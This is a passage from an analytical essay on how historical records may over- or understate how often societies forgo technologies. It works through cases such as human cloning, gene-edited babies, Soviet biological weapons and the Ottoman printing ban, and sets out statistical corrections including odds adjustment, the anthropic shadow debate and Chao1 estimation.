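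Interest could also return. MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the startup R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as backup human bodies, according to an extract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The company denies this, and in a statement quoted by Silicon Canals it called any allegation of intent to create human clones "categorically false". Even if the company is right, a 20-year fall in interest doesn't guarantee that interest will stay low for the next 20 years, so cloning is still a censored case.

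### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that children can pass on, shows how suddenly a technology's classification can change from forgone to built. Scientists described the gene-editing tool CRISPR in June 2012. In November 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had used it on embryos that became two babies, and a third was born within months. A researcher listing forgone technologies in the summer of 2018 could reasonably have included gene-edited babies, but that entry would have been wrong by the end of the year.

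But that depends on which event ends the wait. The wait lasted about six years if the first birth ended it, but if the technology must be in lawful use in clinics, it is still unbuilt after 14. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the practice was still illegal in September 2026. The article was about Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and Tangermann (2026) described fears about where that might lead in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*.

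Neither definition is wrong, but a researcher has to choose one before looking at the outcomes and use it for every case. The researcher has to make the same decision for geoengineering, since releasing a few balloons of sulphur dioxide could be counted as the first use or dismissed as too small to matter.

### How long did successful inventions wait?

In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics (and isn't the Potter of the death-dust study), used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to examine systematically whether people could have made a wide range of inventions earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that for most of them the answer was no, and concludes that most useful technologies arrive quite quickly once they are possible.

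The aeroplane illustrates the method. Powered flight needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date, so the Wright brothers were only about 15 years late in 1903. Emanuel Swedenborg had observed in 1714 that a flying machine would need such an engine, as Sandberg mentions. Counting from 1714 would give a wait of 189 years, nearly all of it before anybody could have succeeded.

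Dating feasibility in hindsight takes judgement, which can be biased. People look for a missing component when the wait was long, as Crawford did with naval flags, but not when it was short. A reader complained that Crawford's model could explain any delay and so wasn't really falsifiable. Looking for missing components in this way could also produce some of the short waits in a study like Potter's, though the aeroplane's dependence on engines is hard to dispute.

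The larger limitation is that such a sample includes only inventions that exist. In the example of ten technologies, a study of inventions would include only the three that people built. Their waits were 5, 10 and 30 years, so the average would be 15 years and every technology in the study would have arrived within 30. The Kaplan-Meier estimate from all ten had more than half still unbuilt after 30 years. Adding 1,000 technologies that nobody ever builds would not change the study's 15-year average.

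Recent inventions create another distortion, which statisticians call right truncation. Something that became feasible in 2000 can be in a 2026 sample only if it was invented within 26 years. Those that take longer are still missing, so waits will seem to have become shorter even if they haven't.

Potter's result suggests that few existing inventions apparently had long waits after becoming feasible. Such waits would be common if people often held technologies back for generations and then gave in, so long delays that end in adoption are probably uncommon, at least among inventions prominent enough to be studied. This counts against the view that restraint is both frequent and always temporary, unless the delays are short. But the result is consistent both with people rarely holding technologies back and with their often doing so permanently.

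### Inventions made twice

The sociologist Robert Merton held that independent multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern" in science, and that discoveries made only once need special explanation. Barnett and colleagues quote him and add examples. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

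These cases are good evidence that a single inventor's restraint often makes little difference. Gray was only hours behind Bell, so the telephone would probably have been developed even if Bell had decided it was a bad idea.

Frequent multiple discovery might suggest that few discoveries are missed. Suppose that 1,000 technologies have an average of two independent inventors each, scattered at random. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random independent events, predicts that about 594 will have at least two inventors, 271 will have one and 135 will have none. A historian who knew the sizes of the first two groups could use the formula to infer the size of the third.

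That calculation works only if inventors succeed or fail independently. A law, a taboo or a funding ban can stop all of them at once. If a shared prohibition kept another 500 technologies from being invented, the historian would still see the same 865 inventions, with the same proportion of multiples, and would still infer that 135 are missing when the true number is 635.

Cloning has examples of both patterns. After Mitalipov's group cloned human embryos, other laboratories quickly did the same, as Merton would have expected. Mitalipov did not try to transfer the embryos into women, and as far as Greely could tell, neither did anyone else.

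## Do the biases make restraint look rarer or more common?

A shared prohibition like the one in the example of 1,000 technologies would make restraint look rarer than it was, because historians would never learn of the 500 inventions it prevented. Other errors can make restraint look more common, such as leaving out most of the technologies that people built or including some that nobody really gave up. The net effect on the base rate depends on how each error changes F, the number of forgone technologies, and B, the number of built ones.

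### Correcting for missing cases

Missing cases are the easiest error to handle mathematically. If each forgone technology has a certain chance of entering the record, and each built one has another, the record will hold about F × p(forgone) forgone technologies and B × p(built) built ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of restraint that a historian observes:

observed odds = (F / B) × p(forgone) / p(built)

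F / B is the true odds, so rearranging gives the correction:

true odds = observed odds × p(built) / p(forgone)

The correction works on odds rather than directly on percentages. Odds are the number of forgone technologies for each built one, so a rate of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4.

The table applies it to two invented histories of 1,000 technologies each. The first record is like an ordinary archive, where built technologies are much easier to find than forgone ones. The second is like a list made by someone looking for examples of restraint, who only occasionally includes built technologies for comparison.

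| | Archive | List made by someone looking for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Truly forgone, truly built | 300, 700 | 100, 900 |
| Recording probabilities | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.05 |
| Recorded as forgone, built | 30, 630 | 50, 45 |
| Rate in the record | 4.5% | 53% |
| Correction to the odds | × 9 | × 0.1 |
| True rate | 30% | 10% |

Restraint was a third as common in the second history as in the first, but a comparison of the two records would make it look nearly twelve times as common.

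Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If an archive has lost its records of 99 per cent of forgone technologies and 99 per cent of built ones, the rate calculated from it is still about right, though the sample is small. Evidence of heavy losses, such as the disappearance of most ancient literature, therefore doesn't show that historians undercount restraint. Showing that would also require evidence that records of forgone technologies were more likely to disappear than records of built ones. Such a difference is plausible, for the reasons given earlier, but nobody has measured it.

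The correction also assumes that every entry is classified correctly, and it magnifies any mistakes. In the archive example, the correction counts each of the 30 forgone technologies as ten. If ten of those 30 entries are false and should be removed altogether, the corrected rate falls from 30 per cent to 22. So a researcher has to check the list for false entries before applying the correction.

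### Bans broken in secret

The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the best-known case of a country appearing to forgo a technology while developing it. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made civilian medicines, and greatly expanded its weapons work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

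In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

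A researcher listing forgone weapons in 1978 could reasonably have included Soviet biological weapons, since there was a signed treaty and no public proof of a violation, but the entry would have been wrong even then. Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, warns that governments and companies will do widely condemned things if they expect to get away with them, and gives Soviet biological weapons research as the best example he can think of.

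Secret pursuit inflates the success rate of restraint by more percentage points than it inflates the ratio r. In the earlier hypothetical history of 1,400 technologies, 20 of 50 attempts at restraint succeeded. If five of those 20 had in fact failed because someone pursued the technology in secret, the success rate would fall from 40 to 30 per cent, and r would fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent.

We can't tell how many other bans people have secretly broken. The Soviet programme came to light partly because it had so many people who could defect. Outsiders might never discover a programme with 50 staff, and Sandberg notes that the biological weapons treaty lacks an enforcement system like the one for chemical weapons. Sandberg also finds that bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. Failures are also hardest to notice in those places,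 so we should trust apparent restraint least where a technology is easiest to hide.

### The Ottoman printing ban

Some famous bans may never have existed. Sandberg doubts the Ottoman printing ban partly because of Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), which traces the story to its apparent origin. In a biography of Gutenberg published in 1584, the French priest André Thevet wrote that Sultan Bayezid II had forbidden Turks to use printed books in 1483, on pain of death, and that Bayezid's son Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted the story, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz argues that the story arose because European scholars wanted to explain why the Ottomans didn't print.

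The evidence that the two decrees never existed is strong. Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, points out that Thevet gave no references and that nothing in the Ottoman archives confirms the decrees. In 1483, the year of the supposed ban, Bayezid received a printed geography book as a gift from Florence. Ten years later, Sephardic Jews set up a press in Istanbul without specific permission from the sultan. In 1588, Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, which dates the first alleged ban to 1485, also calls the claims unfounded.

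Still, Ottoman Muslims had no official press until Ibrahim Müteferrika opened one in 1727, and a missing decree doesn't explain why. In *Printing banned by Islam?*, Pearse (2009) accepts that there is no real evidence for the decrees but thinks there was "plainly a ban in practical effect". He cites a sixteenth-century traveller who reported that the Jewish printers were not allowed to print in Turkish or Arabic. He also quotes Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who spent years among the Ottomans. Marsigli denied any prohibition but said the Turks had turned away Christians and Jews who wanted to introduce printing, to protect the livelihoods of some 90,000 copyists.

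Leber considers low demand a more likely explanation. Readers in the city's other religious communities mainly wanted religious books, and when Ahmed III finally authorised Müteferrika's press, his decree excluded Islamic religious works. A sixteenth-century press under the same rule would have had to rely on books about subjects like geography, history and medicine, which few people read and which merchants could import.

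Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds that many religious scholars and scribes helped printing along, although they are traditionally said to have opposed it to protect their own position. Three judges checked Müteferrika's books for errors, and the people who revived the press after his death were mainly high-ranking scholars. But her evidence begins in 1727, so it can't show what their predecessors thought in 1500.

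A coder could therefore record Ottoman printing as a ban, as informal restraint to protect copyists' jobs, or as a product with too few customers. It usually appears in lists of successful bans, although a ban is the interpretation with the least evidence. The best-documented restriction on Muslim printing is in the decree that authorised it.

### The Chinese sea bans

The Chinese sea bans did exist, but they may not have been a case of technological restraint. The founder of the Ming dynasty introduced the first in 1371, in response to piracy and rebellion. It limited legal foreign trade to official tribute missions. By 1431 coastal officials were proposing to loosen it. The early Qing dynasty later went further and moved whole coastal villages inland to starve out its enemies on Taiwan. Smugglers kept trading despite the bans. After taking Taiwan in 1683, the Qing opened customs offices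 and regulated the trade instead.

*Oceans of History, Seas of Change*, a review of revisionist work on the period, describes far-reaching commercial networks between Ming China and the rest of East Asia, some of them officially approved by the government. So the policy was neither continuous nor very effective, and it targeted trade rather than ships. The closest case to a forgone technology is the great ocean-going fleet, since the Ming court sent out no more large expeditions after the 1430s. But only a state project ended then, and private merchants still sailed.

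Two cases can't show how many other entries on a long list are doubtful. Accounts of famous bans may be less reliable than most, because people repeat a good story without checking it, or more reliable, because historians eventually check. A specialist can investigate doubtful cases one at a time, but can't do that for cases missing from the list.

### Technologies that nobody wanted

Governments can comply fully with a ban without showing restraint if none of them wanted what it prohibits. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 prohibits the military use of techniques that change the weather on a large scale. American forces had tried seeding clouds during the Vietnam War, but Sandberg describes the technology as limited and unreliable, and says that militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist. Governments may have kept to the ban because they had nothing to gain by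 breaking it. Sandberg also sees little interest in blinding lasers, whose prohibition the Red Cross celebrated, although armies have developed other weapons that dazzle people or blind sensors.

This error can be large because it affects the best-documented cases, the ones with treaties and dates. Suppose a list has 50 forgone technologies and 950 built ones, and nobody had any real use for 20 of the 50. Removing those 20 lowers r from 5 per cent to 3.1 per cent.

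However, a lack of interest can itself result from restraint. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers with covid in defiance of the regulator and medical ethics, it might not have survived as a company. An executive who knows this will not be tempted, and may never ask how much money such a trial would make. A historian who found no sign of interest in the company's files might conclude that nobody wanted the trial, when a strong norm had removed the temptation. To classify the case correctly, the historian has to ask what the company would have wanted if nobody were going to punish it. Coding motives strictly can therefore make restraint look rarer than it is.

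### Societies that refused a useful weapon

If a society was conquered because it refused a useful weapon, evidence of the refusal may have disappeared with it. According to military-economic adaptationism, an argument in political science, competition limits how far societies can choose their technologies. Taste, religion or politics may decide what a society adopts over a few decades, but over centuries, neighbours with stronger armies and more productive economies can conquer it or frighten it into copying them.

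In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad make a similar argument about states, which get most of their technology from abroad. They say competition makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because a country that falls behind is open to attack or coercion.

The same odds formula describes the effect on the record, with survival as part of the recording probability. Suppose 100 societies have the chance to adopt a new weapon, and 30 refuse it. Over the next century, rivals destroy 20 of the 30 refusers and 14 of the 70 adopters. A historian who studies only the survivors finds 10 refusers among 66 societies, or 15 per cent, when the true figure was 30 per cent. The adopters were 2.4 times as likely to survive (80 per cent against 33 per cent). Multiplying the observed odds of refusal, 10 to 56, by 2.4 recovers the true odds of 3 to 7.

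Whether this is a bias depends on the question. If we want to know how often societies *choose* restraint, it is a bias, because 20 of the choices are missing. If we want to know how often restraint *lasts*, conquest is one of the ways it ends, and a historian who left out the conquered societies would overstate how often it does last. Refusal was common in the example, but only 10 of the 30 refusals lasted the century, and the other 20 ended in conquest.

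We don't know how often societies were destroyed because they had forgone a technology, and it is easy to exaggerate. Maas warns in *No True Scotland* that judging past civilisations by their competitive fitness introduces a significant survivorship bias. He also gives cases where the better-equipped side lost, including the Bronze Age states that fell to the Sea Peoples, and notes that complex supply chains could leave a state more exposed to ecological shocks. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) cautions that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing. A historian who assumes that the better weapon always wins will attribute every defeat to a weapon the loser lacked. Conquerors also often wrote about the people they conquered, so records of a society's choices can survive its destruction.

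Tokugawa Japan is the usual example of a society that gave up a useful weapon and later had to change. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers for the civil wars. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, tightly controlled gunmaking. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the country then largely went back to the sword, until American warships arrived in 1853 and showed how far it had fallen behind. The shogunate collapsed in 1868, and the new government built a modern army.

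Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. The shogunate regulated guns but never abolished them. Regional lords kept arsenals, and farmers used guns to protect crops from wild animals. Military demand fell mainly because Japan had more than two centuries of peace after the shogunate put down a rebellion in 1638. The 250-year ban in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay is therefore better described as arms control combined with low demand.

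Even in this weaker form, the case suggests that the long refusals we know about probably come disproportionately from sheltered societies. Japan could neglect its guns for so long partly because the sea protected it. A society with aggressive neighbours might have lasted only a generation after making the same choice. If the known cases are skewed in this way, competition makes restraint look rarer than it was, but also longer-lasting than it would have been in less sheltered societies.

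### The anthropic shadow

The survival effect is more extreme for technologies that could have killed everyone. Historians exist only in worlds where that hasn't happened, so they can't find such a disaster in their past. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is named for the histories that observers can't see, and argues that being unable to see them makes us underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

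Their simplest example is an enormous volcanic eruption. Suppose the chance of one in a given period is P, and the chance that humanity survives it is Q. Among the histories with survivors, the share that contain an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or one in 11, so the true chance is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events certain to extinguish humanity.

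The same reasoning applies if the danger is a technology instead of a volcano. Suppose 100 civilisations could each build a machine with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its makers. Fifty refuse and 50 build it, and 45 of the builders die. Fifty of the 55 survivors, or 91 per cent, then have a history of restraint, although only half of the original civilisations refused. In the odds correction, the recording probability is 1 for the refusers and 0.1 for the builders. The shadow would therefore make restraint look more common, which is the opposite of the effect of refusers being conquered.

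This use of the argument goes beyond both sources. Ćirković and colleagues mostly discuss natural hazards such as asteroids, and say that deep history generally tells us little about man-made ones. Maas mentions the anthropic shadow only as a comparison, saying that we should allow for distortions in the history of technology as we do for the shadow in extinction risk.

The paper does discuss one technology, the particle accelerator. Some people feared that high-energy collisions might destroy the planet. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays had been causing far more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Ćirković and colleagues object that survivors would have found an intact Earth however dangerous the collisions were. They prefer an argument by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, who used the ages of planets to estimate that the worst of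 these disasters happens in our galaxy less than once in a billion years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the correction is a mistake. He accepts that, if we knew the true eruption rate, we should expect survivors to find fewer eruptions than that rate implies. But we don't know the rate, and our survival is evidence that it is low, which cancels out the first effect.

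The algebra is short. Suppose people survive *n* periods with *k* eruptions. If the chance of an eruption is P, the probability of any particular history of that kind is

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last term is the chance of surviving all *k* eruptions. It doesn't depend on P, so the best estimate of P is still *k* / *n*, the observed frequency.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same point with a planet where nobody dies, but each catastrophe has some chance of turning the sky permanently green. Inhabitants who see a blue sky have had fewer catastrophes than average, but once they have counted the catastrophes, the colour of the sky is no further evidence about the rate. A second example addresses the objection that survival can't be evidence because nobody could observe the alternative. A player chooses at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other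 once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and lives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000.

One commenter defended the anthropic shadow by arguing that people should calculate probabilities only within the histories they could have seen, because they can never see the fatal ones. The commenter later withdrew the defence. According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, the argument works only if there are many inhabited planets and we treat ourselves as a random draw from observers at the same point in their planet's history, which is an arbitrary choice of reference class. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, adds that this kind of reasoning applies to anything whose selection is uncertain, not only to observers.

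The objections are convincing for estimating a rate from our own history. The odds correction accounts for real cases from our world that are missing from a historian's archive. In the example of the 100 civilisations, the missing cases belong to other worlds, so our own list of dangerous technologies has lost none. Even without the bias, the evidence is weak, because very few technologies could have ended humanity. With *n* so small, any rate calculated from it is close to a guess.

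### Directions, sizes and ranges

The table lists the main biases, including those from earlier sections.

| Bias | Restraint looks | Evidence | Is the size known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped ideas leave fewer records | Rarer | Kempner's interviews; Moser's patent counts, by analogy | No |
| Secret files hold rejected designs | Rarer | Mostly inference | No |
| Observers take restraint for technical failure | Rarer | Maas's argument | No |
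| Rivals conquer societies that refuse | Rarer, but longer-lasting | Milner and Solstad on competition | No |
| Dramatic cases are easier to remember | Rarer or more common | Memory experiments on other subjects | Not for technologies |
| Collectors look for restraint | More common | How AI Impacts and Maas chose cases | No |
| Recent technologies count as forgone too early | More common | Gene-edited babies in 2018 | Roughly, if the dates are known |
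| Actors break bans in secret | More common | Soviet biological weapons | No |
| Some bans are doubtful | More common | Schwartz and Leber on Ottoman printing | Only case by case |
| Nobody wanted the technology | More common | Sandberg on weather weapons; Korzekwa on who stood to gain | No |
| Anthropic shadow | More common, if it is real | Ćirković and colleagues; Thomas disagrees | Disputed, perhaps zero |

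More of the biases in the table overstate restraint than understate it, but one large bias can outweigh five small ones, so their number doesn't determine the net effect. The net effect also depends on the source. In a general archive, the loss of dropped ideas probably matters most, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. In a list compiled to show that restraint happens, the shortage of built technologies almost certainly matters more, which makes restraint look more common than it was.

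Without sizes, the odds correction gives a range. Take a record with 50 forgone technologies and 950 built ones, or 5 per cent:

| p(built) / p(forgone) | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 9 | 32% |
| 100 | 84% |

The record gives one number, the observed odds, but the formula has two unknowns, the true odds and the ratio of recording probabilities. Any true rate above zero and below 100 per cent therefore fits the record for some value of the ratio. Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't help, because a record twice as long, with 100 forgone technologies and 1,900 built ones, has the same odds and would lead to the same table.

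Taking the middle of the range doesn't help either, because the result depends on how the middle is calculated. Suppose someone thinks the ratio is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. The two corrected rates are 0.5 and 34 per cent, which average about 17.5 per cent. Averaging the two ratios before correcting the rate gives 21 per cent. Treating the tenfold errors as cancelling out gives 5 per cent.

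Even partial knowledge of the biases narrows the range of possible rates. If built technologies are at least as likely to enter this record as forgone ones, the true rate of forgoing is 5 per cent or more, provided the entries are sound. If a researcher can defend the claim that built technologies are between 3 and 9 times as likely to enter, the range is 14 to 32 per cent. If up to 20 of the 50 forgone entries might also be false, the bottom of that range drops to about 9 per cent.

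## Can the missing cases be counted?

To narrow that range further, a researcher would need to estimate roughly how many forgone technologies are missing from the record. One way to try is to start from a sampling frame, a list of candidate technologies drawn up without regard to whether anyone later built them, and find out what happened to each. The other is to compare several incomplete lists of forgone technologies and use their overlap to estimate how many cases they all missed.

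### A hundred forecasts from 1967

Old forecasts make useful sampling frames because the forecasters chose technologies before their outcomes were known. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half of the forecast technologies had arrived on time. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) puts the figure at about 45 per cent and describes the method. Eight experts independently scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a wrong prediction, and 5 that the expert couldn't see what the forecasters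 had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

This scale measures both whether the technology exists and how good the prediction was. If five of the eight experts gave a forecast a 2 and the other three gave it a 3, the average would be 2.4, and the forecast would fail even though most of the panel thought it had come true. Vague wording also led to disagreement. The experts agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

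Still, if 45 of the innovations on this list arrived and 55 did not, people deliberately refused at most 55, so the ratio r for the list is at most 55 per cent. The true figure must be far lower, because people fail to build things for many other reasons.

### Sorting the failures

The panel's scale has no score for a technology that people could have built but refused. To calculate a rate of restraint, someone would have to classify each of the 55 as infeasible, uneconomic, merely late or deliberately refused. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, made a start by observing that automated department stores were feasible but unwanted, and that nobody lived in undersea colonies. The table sorts those two forecasts, and three of the four that Albright's panel rated worst, under illustrative headings.

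| Forecast for 2000 | Likeliest heading | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Human hibernation for months or years | Infeasible | It may only be late |
| Undersea colonies | Uneconomic | Hardly anyone has tried to build one |
| Automated department stores | Uneconomic | Kay's reason is lack of demand, which can change |
| Cheap, effective ground-based missile defence | Infeasible | A 1972 treaty also restricted it |
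| Nuclear explosives for excavation and mining | Deliberately refused | They may not have been worth the cost |

The panel treated the forecast about nuclear explosives as one of the worst, but Soviet engineers set off more than 100 nuclear devices for civil purposes, so the technology was clearly possible. AI Impacts lists the use of nuclear explosions in construction as a plausible case. A forecast that looks foolish in hindsight may have failed because people decided against the technology.

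Sorting the cases matters as much as the frame. In an invented example, a coder sorts the 55 into 15 infeasible, 20 uneconomic, 15 late and 5 refused, so r in 2000 is 5 out of 50, or 10 per cent. If people build all 15 of the late ones by 2026, r falls to 5 out of 65, or 7.7 per cent, although the number refused is the same. If a second coder attributes three of the five refusals to cost, r in 2000 is 2 out of 47, or 4.3 per cent.

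Kahn and Wiener also chose technologies they expected to succeed. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts, and a technology that looked likely to provoke a ban would have been a poor candidate for such a list. Their book has two other lists, one of 25 less likely innovations and one of ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000. A researcher should probably use all 135 items from the three lists.

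### Japan's surveys

Japan has a much larger set of forecasts. Since 1971 its government has surveyed experts about every five years on when particular scientific and technical developments will happen. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) covers the first five surveys, which contained 4,320 topics, many of which appeared more than once. Panels of experts judged that about 70 per cent of the topics had been wholly or partly realised.

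Most of that 70 per cent is "partly". Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (2011), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, gives the position about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

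The share of the 1992 topics that had not been realised is either 32 or 90 per cent, depending on how a researcher treats the middle column. That column could also include unrecognised cases of restraint, since a technology that some countries use and others ban might well be placed there.

Unlike Albright's, the Japanese panels also recorded why topics had not been realised. The five main reasons were technical difficulty, social problems, cost, the arrival of an alternative technology, and low need. Technical difficulty was the most common. Social problems and low need were relatively frequent in the first two surveys, which had more topics about society, so the mix of reasons depends partly on what the organisers chose to ask.

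None of the five reasons means deliberate refusal. "Social problems" comes closest, and it includes two topics that might qualify: releasing genetically modified organisms to clean up pollution, and disposing of high-level nuclear waste. But it also includes a plan to spend 1 per cent of the cost of public buildings on their appearance, which isn't a technology. Refusals could also be listed under "cost" if regulation made the technology expensive, as it did for American reactors. A researcher could use the listed reasons to decide where to look first, but would still have to investigate each topic.

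### The Media Lab

Lists of projects have an advantage over forecasts because somebody was already spending money on each item. Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab described the projects he saw there and what its researchers expected to come of them. Gwern returned to the book about three decades later in *Timing Technology* and found the expectations remarkably accurate. Much of what Brand described had become ordinary, though the researchers were often wrong about the timing, and other people usually made the money.

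Gwern doesn't count how many projects succeeded and how many failed, so his essay gives no rate. Brand chose which Media Lab projects to write about, so the lab's own budgets and annual reports would be a better basis for a count. The lab worked on computing and communications, where Albright found that about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true, compared with less than about half in every other field, so forgone technologies are probably scarcer there than in medicine or weapons research.

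Gwern's examples are more useful as a warning about misclassifying cases. Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair could see a videophone, but the public didn't take it up. People later explained that nobody wanted to put on make-up before answering the telephone. By 2012 Gwern's aunt was making video calls on her iPhone. A coder working in 1990 would have had good reason to label the videophone "uneconomic" or "unwanted", although it was only late. A coder could also mistake a technology that wasn't good enough yet for a case of restraint, if there was a plausible ethical objection to it.

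### What no such list contains

Many other forecasts could be used. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked American predictions from those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 more. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that the existing studies of this kind, including Albright's, share many limitations, so the forecasts need careful handling. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, measured how much interpretation forecasts needed before they could be scored. If a forecast needs a lot of interpretation, coders can more easily find the restraint they expect.

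More lists of this kind would still miss the technologies that all forecasters leave out, such as ideas that nobody has had, secret weapons, and taboo subjects that scientists keep to themselves. Each gap removes possible cases of restraint, so the estimate of r will tend to be too low.

Forecasters also miss technologies that people did build. According to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the success of wireless telephony surprised even some of its inventors and promoters. The Delphi method makes such omissions more likely because it pulls experts towards the majority view. Experts in Japan's sixth Delphi survey predicted that people would be able to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. The news about Dolly the sheep came soon after the survey, in February 1997. Yokoo accepts that the surveys may have ignored minority opinions and missed important technologies. If those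 technologies were later built, leaving them out makes r too high.

We don't know which kind of omission is larger, so a rate from a forecast list applies only to technologies that well-informed people were willing to predict in public at a certain date.

### Estimating from overlap

Biologists have a way to count fish that they never see. They catch and mark 100 fish, put them back, and later catch 50. If 10 of the 50 have marks, then marked fish seem to make up a fifth of the lake's population, which must be about 500. This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula:

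N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both.

The formula also works for lists if certain assumptions hold. The population must stay the same between the two counts, and researchers must be able to tell when both lists contain the same item. The lists must also be independent, so that being on one doesn't make an item more or less likely to be on the other. If the same items are easier to find for both lists, the overlap will be too large and N too small.

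A second method, the Chao1 estimator, uses the number of times each item turns up. If a naturalist has seen most species many times, there are probably few left to find, whereas if most have turned up only once, many more are probably still unseen. The estimate of the unseen number is

f₀ = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice.

For the 1,000 technologies with an average of two independent inventors each, the Poisson distribution gives 271 with exactly one inventor and 271 with exactly two. The formula then yields 271² / 542, or about 135, which is the number that had no inventor. When some species are harder to see than others, the true number of unseen species is larger than the formula gives, so Chao1 is best understood as a lower bound.

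### Lost romances

In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) used Chao1 to estimate how much medieval heroic and chivalric fiction has disappeared. They treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. They compiled counts for Dutch, English, French, German, Icelandic and Irish from existing scholarly catalogues.

They found 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts. Of these, 326 works survive in a single manuscript and 143 in exactly two, so the estimate of lost works is 326² / (2 × 143), or about 372. The estimated total is therefore about 1,170 works, of which 68 per cent survive. Extending the method to manuscripts gives an estimated original total of about 40,600, of which 9 per cent survive.

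Estimated survival rates vary widely by language. English has 69 known works, of which 42 survive in one manuscript and only eight in two, so Kestemont and colleagues estimate that 39 per cent of the original works survive. For Irish, with 69 works in one manuscript and 54 in two, they estimate 81 per cent. They think Irish and Icelandic works survived better partly because scribes had spread their copying more evenly across them. By contrast, many French works existed in only a few copies, which made them easy to lose.

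The result for manuscripts agrees fairly well with independent evidence. Historians had already looked for the books named in medieval library catalogues and estimated that about 7 per cent of ordinary manuscripts survive. This agreement is a strength of the study, because overlap methods produce an estimate whether or not their assumptions hold.

Applying the same method to forgone technologies would mean treating each independent record of a refusal as a sighting. The method works for medieval literature because scholars mostly agree on what counts as one work, popular works left dozens of copies, and many copies were destroyed for reasons that had little to do with the text, as when bookbinders cut up parchment to strengthen spines. But a decision to turn down a technology may leave only one file in one archive, and the reason for the decision may also be why the file is secret.

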